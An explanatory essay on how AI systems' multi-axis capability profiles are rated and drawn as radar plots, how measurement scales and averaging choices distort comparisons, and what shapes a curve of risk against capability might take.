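# Displaying the capability and risk profiles of AI systems, and how risk changes with capability

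## Profiles, levels and the possible shapes of a risk curve

An AI system can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so a single score describes it badly. Researchers, developers and regulators often rate a system on several scales, such as how far it can act without supervision, how many kinds of task it can handle and how well it reasons. They then show the ratings on one chart, usually a radar plot, which has one spoke for each scale. Each rating is a mark on its spoke, and lines join the marks into a polygon.

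This practice raises the questions of how a chart should show a system with several ratings, and how much a system's risk changes when it moves up one level on a scale. The questions are connected because the spacing of levels on a chart can suggest how much the risk changes. Radar plots ordinarily put levels 1 to 5 at equal distances along each spoke. A reader who sees a system move from 2 to 3 and then from 3 to 4 can easily conclude that the risk grew by the same amount both times. The ratings may contain no evidence that it did, since whoever drew the chart chose the equal spacing.

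### Axes, levels and profiles

A car buyer's guide, for example, might rate each model on driving automation, crash protection and luggage space. Each of these dimensions is an axis. A level is a numbered step on an axis, defined by a description or a test result. The Society of Automotive Engineers already recognises six levels of driving automation, from 0, where the driver does everything, through 2, where the car combines several automated functions but the driver must stay engaged, to 5, where the car drives itself under all conditions. A car's profile is its set of levels across all the axes. A car rated 2 for automation, 4 for crash protection and 3 for luggage space has the profile (2, 4, 3), which forms a lopsided triangle on a radar plot.

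Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the levels of driving automation to the autonomy of AI agents in general and added three more axes. One is efficacy, which covers how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. They present higher levels of efficacy as having more potential impact and therefore more risk, though only as a rough guide. Published frameworks therefore already link level to risk.

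We also can't tell from the driving level numbers alone whether each one-level increase matters equally for crashes. Between levels 1 and 2, the car goes from one automated function to several working together. Between levels 3 and 4, the driver no longer has to be ready to take over, at least under specified conditions.

### What the numbers on an axis mean

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by what we can validly do with their numbers. Apart from scales whose numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, he distinguished three kinds.

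An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. On the familiar ten-point scale, talc is 1, corundum 9 and diamond 10, so diamond scratches corundum and corundum scratches talc. The numbers don't show whether the gap between 9 and 10 is larger than the gap between 1 and 2. Stevens warned that an average taken on such a scale is wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he didn't want to ban such averages, because they often give useful results.

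An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same as the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C, but it doesn't follow that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, which is not a doubling.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. A 4-metre plank is twice as long as a 2-metre plank, whether measured in metres or feet. Counts also have a true zero, so 20 harmful incidents are twice as many as 10.

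On a logarithmic scale, each equal step multiplies a ratio quantity by the same factor. An increase of ten decibels, for example, means ten times the sound power, so a sound of 80 decibels has a hundred times the power of one at 60, although the number 80 is only a third larger. Stevens allowed logarithmic transformations only on ratio scales. A set of ranked descriptions therefore doesn't become a logarithmic axis when someone labels each level "ten times" the last, unless the levels correspond to a quantity that can be multiplied by ten.

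Levels of autonomy or generality defined by descriptions are ordinal unless someone has measured the distances between them. People want a ratio scale for risk, so that they can tell whether it has doubled. A risk curve therefore tends to have an ordinal scale on the horizontal axis and, at best, a ratio scale on the vertical axis, so its bends depend partly on how someone numbered the levels.

### Risk as expected harm

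The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words. Safety engineers have a slightly fuller definition, proposed by Kaplan and Garrick in 1981, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025).

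The meaning of "combination" is open, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) works through several readings. The simplest is expected harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible harmful outcome by its severity and adding up the results.

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

Here $E$ is an outcome, $P(E)$ is its probability and $s(E)$ is its severity. If a system has a 30% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and a 70% chance of causing none, the expected harm is 300. Expected harm is useful for drawing a curve because it gives each level a single number.

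Measuring risk by expected harm can obscure rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm of size 1,000,000 has the same expected harm as a certain harm of size 1, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that an extreme but improbable harm can come out as "minimal risk" under this approach. They think the AI Act puts severity first, since it prohibits some practices however small the probability of harm. Calculating expected harm also requires a numerical measure of severity. Money can measure damage to property, but it is poorly suited to measuring harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. Some scholars propose ranking such harms instead, but ranks can't be meaningfully multiplied by probabilities.

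Probabilities are hard to estimate at the top of a capability scale, where the worst outcomes have never occurred. A frequentist, who estimates probabilities from recorded frequencies, may assign zero probability to an event absent from the data. A Bayesian updates a prior estimate as evidence arrives, and so gets a number above zero. The upper end of a risk curve can therefore depend more on the choice of method than on observed data.

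### Capability, propensity, exposure and safeguards

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it. Several factors besides a system's capabilities affect how much harm follows.

Capability is what a system can do; *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds "under ideal conditions". Propensity is how readily it behaves harmfully in real use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation and still hand out responsibilities unfairly because of a gender or age bias, which more capability wouldn't fix. Propensities are also awkward to show on a radar plot, because each spoke runs only one way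 from the centre. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses a scale from −3 to +3, with opposite tendencies at the two ends.

Exposure is how much and where people use a system, and therefore how often it could cause harm. Risk assessors also use the word for whatever a hazard might affect, as in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), but for software, the number and place of uses is often a practical way to estimate this. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the harm, such as filters, monitoring, or requiring a person to approve an action. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, as what should be assessed, because the model alone doesn't determine how harm would come about.

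Some invented numbers show how the four factors interact. Suppose a system handles 10 million requests a year, and one in 100,000 gives it an opening to do serious damage, which makes 100 openings. It is capable of the damage in half of them, it attempts the damage in a tenth of the cases where it could, and safeguards stop four attempts out of five. The result is one harmful event a year. Now suppose the next version is capable in all 100 cases and has the same propensity, but better safeguards stop nineteen attempts in twenty. The expected number of harmful events falls to one every two years, even though capability has doubled. With the old safeguards it would have risen to two a year, but the system's rating on the capability axis would be the same in both cases.

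### Which risk the curve shows

Total risk is the expected harm that occurs with the system in the world. Uplift is the part that access to the system adds, compared with no access. The two can grow at very different rates, as in a pilot study by Murray and colleagues of one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. Without a language model, the group had an estimated 25% chance of success. Experts raised this to 30–35% for a group with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a group with a model able to solve the hardest tasks in the study's benchmark. Taking the midpoints, the total chance of success rises from 32.5% to 52.5%, a factor of about 1.6, while the uplift rises from 7.5 to 27.5 percentage points, a factor of nearly 4. In proportional terms, the same estimates therefore give a much steeper curve for uplift than for total risk.

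The baseline can also shift. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. A new model that only matches one already on the market adds little marginal risk, even if both give a large uplift over having no AI.

Risk per use also differs from risk summed over all uses. Gasiola and colleagues note that the chance of harm from one interaction with a system is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year can be high. Suppose a system causes harm once in a million uses and is used 10 million times a year. The expected number of harms is 10 a year, and at least one is practically certain if the uses are independent. If its successor is half as likely to cause harm per use but is used 50 million times a year, the expected number rises to 25.

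### The candidate shapes

The table gives invented figures for expected harm per year, in arbitrary units, at five levels of some capability axis.

| Shape | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Each level adds 10 |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | Each level doubles the last |
| Threshold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | One jump, after level 3 |
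| S-shaped | 5 | 18 | 50 | 82 | 95 | Slow, then steep, then slow |
| Falling | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | Each level removes 10 |
| Humped | 10 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 10 | Highest in the middle |

The linear and exponential rows agree at levels 1 and 2, so a reader couldn't tell them apart from those two levels alone. By level 5, the exponential value is more than three times the linear one. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the exponential row becomes a straight line, since each doubling takes up the same height, and the linear row becomes a curve that flattens as it rises.

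"Exponential" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary talk: an exponential curve grows by the same factor at each step. The series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 is superlinear, meaning that each increase (3, 5, 7, 9) is larger than the one before. But it isn't exponential, because the factor from one level to the next falls from 4 to about 1.6. Evidence that risk accelerates would not show whether its growth is exponential or only superlinear.

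In the threshold row, risk doesn't change until capability reaches a particular level, and then it jumps. This differs from a capability threshold, which is a level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* quotes one that Anthropic set in 2025, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A developer can set a capability threshold even if risk rises smoothly, just as a road can have a speed limit even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous one kilometre an hour above it.

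The S-shaped row comes from the logistic function, with a ceiling of 100 and its midpoint at level 3:

$$R(L) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-1.5(L-3)}}$$

$R$ is the risk, $L$ is the level and 1.5 sets the steepness. Test designers use the same curve for the chance that someone of a given ability solves a problem of a given difficulty, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from it in their work on AI systems. They note that the curve becomes a step as the steepness grows without limit. With 15 in place of 1.5, the risk is practically 0 at level 2, exactly 50 at level 3 and practically 100 at level 4, so a threshold is an extreme case of an S. The lower end of an S can look exponential, as in the first three figures in the row, which are 5, 18 and 50. A curve for probability alone has to stop rising exponentially somewhere because a probability can't exceed 1, but severity has no such fixed limit.

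Risk might also fall as capability rises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions that greater capability may strengthen safeguards too, which is one way this could happen. If risk rose and then fell, the most dangerous systems would be in the middle of the capability axis. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build a similar humped curve for success at a task, rather than risk, by multiplying a rising logistic curve by a falling one. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best, and a system can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. On their account, only propensities produce such a hump, while success always rises with capability. A humped curve of risk against capability would therefore need some other mechanism, such as safeguards that lag behind the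 danger at first and catch up only at high capability.

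## Published profiles of AI systems and how they are drawn

A curve of risk against capability needs levels along its horizontal axis, and someone has to decide which level a real system has reached. Since 2025, several groups have published such ratings or methods for producing them. Experts made some of the ratings by comparing systems with written descriptions. Others come from tests, many adapted from those psychologists use on people.

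### Levels assigned by judgement

In April 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. At level 1 of autonomy, a system can automate one task while the person it works for directly oversees everything else. At level 5, it does everything without oversight, which they consider undesirable unless the system is contained, well aligned and limited in what it can do. Goal complexity starts with a single goal that the agent pursues directly. At level 3, the agent breaks a goal into subgoals, and at level 5 it also generates its own goals and interprets vague instructions. Level 1 of generality is mastery of one task, such as a single game, and level 5 covers every cognitive task that people perform.

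The efficacy rating combines an agent's causal impact with the type of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, mediated or physical. In a simulated environment, such as a board game, operators can often undo what the agent did. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on the world directly, and its effects may be irreversible.

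| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the row of zeros, the score rises by one with each step down or to the right. Complete control of a simulation therefore scores 3, the same as constrained action in the physical world. This is hard to accept as a guide to risk, because a robot arm with a few permitted movements can injure someone and a program that controls everything in a video game can't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the values only as a rough guide. They expect that the weights may need adjusting, and that speed, scale or reversibility could be worth adding.

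They rated four systems and drew a separate four-spoke radar plot for each.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, ranks higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy because it chooses its moves unaided, although people start and end its games. ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to begin each task and check the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on efficacy because its tools let it control a browser and call other software. Waymo's driverless car scores 4 on efficacy because it acts on real roads among other people, but only 2 on generality because it only drives.

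The evidence for each rating is a short paragraph of reasons. Another rater could reasonably disagree, for instance about whether Claude and Waymo handle goals of the same complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention quantities that might replace judgement, such as "empowerment", a number from 0 to 1 for how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, and the time a person would need for the tasks an agent can complete. They used neither in these ratings. The systems are also old for the field, with ChatGPT-3.5 dating from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024.

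A profile can change while the underlying model stays the same. Adding tools, memory or a reasoning procedure can raise a rating, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reassessing agents regularly and for each deployment. They also write that efficacy rises sharply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. Efficacy looks like a capability axis, but on this account it also partly reflects exposure, and the matrix has no entry for the number of users.

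The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, also relied on experts for its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025. The indicators cover nine domains with five levels each. Level 1 describes abilities that AI has had for a long time, and level 5 means that AI can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The experts rated the state of the art in November 2024. They put four domains at level 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They put the other five at level 2: social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The OECD presents the ratings in a table, with a description of what AI can do beside each number.

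The nine ratings are drawn from different systems. Creativity is rated 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies, while the experts considered large language models typical level 2 systems in that domain. The ratings for manipulation and robotics are based on factory arms and delivery robots. A polygon drawn from all nine ratings would therefore not show the profile of any existing system.

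The polygon would also look nearly round because the experts wrote each scale with developments already achieved on the lower levels and those still to come on the upper ones. The OECD acknowledges that the cluster of 2s and 3s is an indirect consequence of this design. A level also doesn't mean the same thing in every domain. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, disappears at level 5 of the knowledge scale. Critical thinking, which would help prevent it, appears at level 5 of the language scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD says it may need to harmonise this in later versions. Until it does, a 3 for vision and a 2 for problem solving are poor evidence that AI is better at vision than at problem solving.

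### Scores from tests designed for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, on a radar plot with ten axes, one for each cognitive domain. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth ten points, so a system's total score is a percentage.

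| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domains divide into narrower abilities, each with its own weight. In reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the one for adaptation. Speed consists of ten one-point items, including using a mouse, for which the example task is drawing circles quickly. Planning, for which the example task is arranging a trip through three cities under constraints,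 therefore counts as much toward the total as using a mouse. The radar plot shows only the ten domain scores, so most of its readers won't know this.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. The example tasks include repeating a grocery list from earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers disguise this gap by giving models very long inputs, which keep the relevant history in working memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say this one takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

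People grade the tests by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, sometimes with public datasets, but they usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Graders can therefore use newer tests as they appear, and a company can't get full marks just by training its model on a fixed set of questions. However, two graders can reach different totals. The published figures have no error margins, so it is unclear how much of a difference of a few points would remain if someone else graded the tests.

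Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) wanted a firmer comparison with people. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also uses ten axes, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several faculties. Mathematics and reading have no axes of their own. Neither does speed, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, although the paper recommends measuring it throughout. The same model could easily look lopsided on one of these ten-axis charts and fairly even on the other.

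The method has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally ones that have never been public. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what share of the sample the system outperforms. A system that beats 70 people in 100 at reasoning gets a 70 on that spoke. This score has a clear meaning, unlike the 7 out of 10 in *A Definition of AGI*. But percentiles are ranks, so moving from the 50th to the 60th may take a far smaller gain in ability than moving from the 89th to the 99th. And once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, it stays at the edge of the chart however much more capable it becomes, which makes the chart less useful for showing how risk changes among very capable systems.

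Burnell and colleagues want an uncertainty range around each score because the tasks may be poor or may measure something other than the faculty they target, and because the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task. They recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, but admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The profile does not cover propensities, so a cautious system and a reckless one could both score at the 99th percentile on every spoke of the chart.

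The three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Newer models mostly get a single number

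Detailed profiles have not kept pace with new models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD said that its ratings needed updating and that it planned new scales for early 2026.

The easiest ratings to find for recent models are composite scores. GPT-5 scores 150 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.5. The uncertainty ranges of the last two overlap heavily. The testing firm Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* (2026) reports that the firm replaced three of its tests because the top models had largely mastered them, and that GPT-5.2 then led with 51. GPT-5.5 later reached 60, three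 points ahead of its nearest rivals. The same outlet's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5 was also more likely to give wrong answers with confidence. Someone deciding whether to rely on it for medical or legal questions would want to know that, but can't learn it from the composite score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, collected scores on 17 benchmarks that Google published for its own models and two competitors. Together they approximate a profile of models from 2025. The scores are uneven. GPT-5.1 got 94% on a mathematics competition and 3.5% on a test of understanding what is on a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% and 36.2% on the same two tests, and Gemini 3 Pro got 95% and 72.7%.

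### What a single score loses

Adding up a profile discards its shape. ChatGPT-3.5's ratings from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sum to 10. So would the ratings of a machine at (4, 4, 1, 1), which works largely unsupervised in the physical world at one narrow job. The two would call for quite different precautions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't compute a total, but Hendrycks and colleagues do. Their AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, each expressed as a percentage:

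$$\text{AGI score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i$$

GPT-5 scores 57%. The score counts points on a list of tasks, and the remaining 43 may take more or less work than the first 57. The subtitle of *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay by a co-author of the definition and a journalist colleague, nevertheless treats the score as a distance, suggesting that AI is "already halfway to AGI". Khoja forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

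Fourati objects to the mean itself. It lets strength on one axis make up for the complete absence of ability on another, and he thinks general intelligence requires adequate competence on every axis. Hendrycks and colleagues see the problem too. Their own example is a system with an overall score of 90% and nothing for memory storage, which would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Fourati wants to change the total. He replaces the mean with a family of means:

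$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of axes, and $p$ sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root. At $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores harder still. A system with scores of 90 and 10 on two axes gets 50, 30 and 18 from these three means, while one with 50 and 50 gets 50 from all of them. To avoid picking a single $p$, Fourati averages over the whole range from −1 to 1:

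$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

Fourati replaces scores of zero with a millionth of the full score, because the formula uses a negative power and zero can't be raised to one. He got 24% for GPT-5, whose total score was then 58%, and 7% for GPT-4. With the current published scores, the formula gives about 23% for GPT-5.

That result depends heavily on the value substituted for zero. The table applies Fourati's method to GPT-5's published scores, first with his value, then with one percentage point instead, and then with memory storage raised from 0 to 30%, a change he also simulated.

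| Summary of GPT-5's profile (%) | Zero becomes 0.0001 | Zero becomes 1 | Memory storage at 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 15 | 39 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 | 49 |
| Coherence score | 23 | 36 | 54 |

Using 1% of human memory as the substitute value instead of 0.0001% changes the coherence score by 13 points, although no hand-graded test can distinguish the two. The comparison between models depends less on this choice. With the 1% substitute, GPT-4 gets about 12%, and GPT-5 still scores roughly three times as high.

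The last column shows how strongly a single weakness affects the coherence score. Adding thirty points to GPT-5's memory storage score raises its coherence score from 23 to 54. Adding them to its reasoning score instead, which would go from 70 to 100, would raise coherence only to about 24. The arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 60 in both cases. The jump to 54 will seem about right to readers who think an AI without lasting memory is fundamentally incomplete, but far too large to those who want to track improvement across all abilities.

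The choice of mean can change a ranking even when no score is zero. Across the 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one of 56 or 57. Their geometric means are about 40 and 42, which puts Claude ahead, largely because GPT-5.1 did so badly on the screen test. No fact about which model is "more capable overall" settles which order is correct.

Fourati offers some outside support for his numbers. His 24% for GPT-5 is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of it got about 18% and 10%. His 7% for GPT-4 is close to its 6% on a hard collection of language tasks. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one difficult test need not match a summary of ten abilities. GPT-5's score in the nineties on the mathematics competition, for example, is well above even the arithmetic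 mean. His objection to averaging is more persuasive when he applies it within the domains. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing comes entirely from recognising speech and producing a voice, and it hides scores of zero for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words.

There is still a good case for the simple mean. Anyone can check it by hand and see how much each domain contributed. Scores of zero don't have to be replaced with another number, and progress on any axis raises the mean. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Strength in one ability can also partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a long input lets a model without lasting memory finish many jobs that seem to require it. Fourati considers the harmonic mean too punitive and recommends reporting the simple mean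 beside his own score. His objection to using the mean alone seems right, but printing the lowest rating next to the mean would convey most of what his measure adds, and more plainly.

Either kind of average can understate risk. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, could arrive before AGI. Such a system might know a great deal of biology but have no sense of rhythm and no lasting memory. Those weaknesses would lower its mean score despite its dangerous strength, and would lower its coherence score much further.

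An alternative is to compare the profile with what a particular activity demands, so that a weakness counts only where the activity needs that ability. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) does this for jobs by calculating the gap between the nine capability ratings and the requirements of each occupation. Current AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. It falls furthest short in jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility for complex decisions. Closing the gap depends mainly on progress in language and reasoning for some occupations, and in robotics and machine vision for others. A risk assessor could make the same comparison for each kind of harm, but would first need to know which abilities the harm requires and at what level.

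## How well people read radar plots and their alternatives

Publishing all of a system's ratings keeps information that an average would lose. But a radar plot joins the ratings into a polygon, and the polygon's area works as a single score. A reader who glances at two polygons will probably assume that the larger one belongs to the more capable or more dangerous system, without reading any of the ratings.

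### What the polygon's area measures

Take a chart with $n$ equally spaced spokes and ratings $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ in order around the circle. Two neighbouring spokes meet at the centre at an angle of $2\pi/n$, and the line between their marks closes a triangle. The area of a triangle is half the product of two sides and the sine of the angle between them. Adding up the $n$ triangles gives the area of the polygon:

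$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sin\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)\left(r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + \dots + r_{n-1}r_n + r_nr_1\right)$$

Doubling every rating on a radar plot quadruples the polygon's area, because each term in the area formula multiplies two ratings. A system rated level 4 on every axis gets a polygon four times as large as a system rated level 2.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show how much this matters. In the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, AlphaGo has (3, 1, 2, 1) and Waymo has (4, 4, 4, 2), so the totals are 7 and 14. With four spokes the sine is 1, and the areas are

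$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3+2+2+3) = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(16+16+8+8) = 24.$$

A twofold difference in the totals looks almost fivefold on the plot, and the reader sees only the larger ratio. Neither ratio means much, because the levels are ordinal.

The formula multiplies only neighbouring ratings, so the area also depends on which axes are adjacent. Here are two invented systems, each with ratings that add up to 10, before and after the designer swaps the second and third axes.

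| Order of the axes | System A | Area of A | System B | Area of B |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Original | (4, 1, 4, 1) | 8 | (3, 3, 2, 2) | 12.5 |
| Second and third swapped | (4, 4, 1, 1) | 12.5 | (3, 2, 3, 2) | 12 |

In the original order, B looks more than 50% larger than A. After the swap, A looks slightly larger, although neither system has changed. With four axes, the area formula simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}(r_1+r_3)(r_2+r_4)$, so for a given set of ratings, the area depends on which ones are opposite each other. A's polygon is long and thin when its two 4s are opposite, and bulges towards one corner when they are adjacent.

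With more axes, a single zero can greatly reduce the polygon's area. If the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* go around the circle in the order of the earlier table, GPT-5's polygon covers 37% of the full chart, compared with its total score of 57%. The zero for memory storage leaves the triangles on both sides of it with no area. The neighbouring domains, working memory and memory retrieval, score 4 each. Moving the zero between the axes for mathematics and for reading and writing, which both score 10, would shrink the polygon to 29% of the chart.

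*Off the radar*, an article in the statistics magazine Significance, points out that only the distance of each corner from the centre comes purely from the data. The shape, sides, angles and area also depend on the order chosen for the axes. Some researchers have nevertheless used the area as a composite score. *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators*, a reply to one such proposal, argues that the proposal's author knew about the limitations but underestimated their severity.

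There is a way to repair the area. The origami plot, which Duan and colleagues devised, adds an extra spoke halfway between each pair of real ones and puts a mark at the same fixed distance $c$ on every extra spoke. Each real rating then has two constants for neighbours, and the area becomes

$$A = c\,\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)\left(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n\right)$$

The order no longer matters, and doubling the ratings only doubles the area. But the area is now proportional to the simple total of the ratings, so it has all the weaknesses of a total.

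*Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) uses origami plots to compare ways of producing anonymised and synthetic data. It first inverts the measures of risk, so that a longer spoke always means a better result. It's hard to do the same for AI profiles, because people don't agree on whether a longer spoke is better. For example, more autonomy is good for a customer who wants a job done but bad for whoever has to contain the accidents.

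### Reading values from a circle

A careful reader can ignore the area and look at the ratings one by one. *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) provided a basis for measuring how accurately people make such judgements. Their later *An experiment in graphical perception* compared six basic judgements. People judged positions most accurately, followed by lengths, then angles and slopes, and judged areas least accurately. The distance between the objects they compared also affected their accuracy.

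These results favour charts with one straight scale. On a dot plot, where each rating is a dot on a shared horizontal scale, the reader compares positions. On a radar plot, comparing a system's autonomy with its generality means comparing two lengths that point in different directions. Comparing two systems on a single spoke of the same chart is easier, because both marks lie on the same scale. The outline adds angles, slopes and an area, which people judge least accurately.

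However, the advantage of a shared scale depends on the question. The Psychonomic Society's *You can obscure a lot by just plotting* describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues with dot plots, ordinary bar charts and bars that didn't start from a common line. When participants compared two single values, they did worse with the misaligned bars and about equally well with the other two. When they compared two groups of six values, this disadvantage seemed to disappear. A radar plot may therefore be less of a handicap for judging which AI system is stronger overall than for judging which is more autonomous.

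*Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance* (Tandon, Abdul-Rahman and Borgo, 2022) compared straight charts with circular ones. Of the 90 participants, 30 had backgrounds in business, 30 in law and political science, and 30 in mathematics and computer science. They answered multiple-choice questions about COVID-19 figures for 7 or 14 countries. Each question required them to use two charts side by side, a vertical bar chart and either another straight bar chart or a circular one.

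| Background | Loss of accuracy with circular charts (points) | Extra time per question (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Law and political science | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The loss was about ten points whether people did well or badly on a paper-folding test of spatial ability. In one of the circular charts, the bars curved around the centre, and in the other they pointed outwards from a ring. Neither was a radar plot, though the second had bars pointing in different directions, like a radar plot's spokes, with no outline joining their ends. The figures are therefore indirect evidence about radar plots, and we can't tell from them whether the outline helps or hurts.

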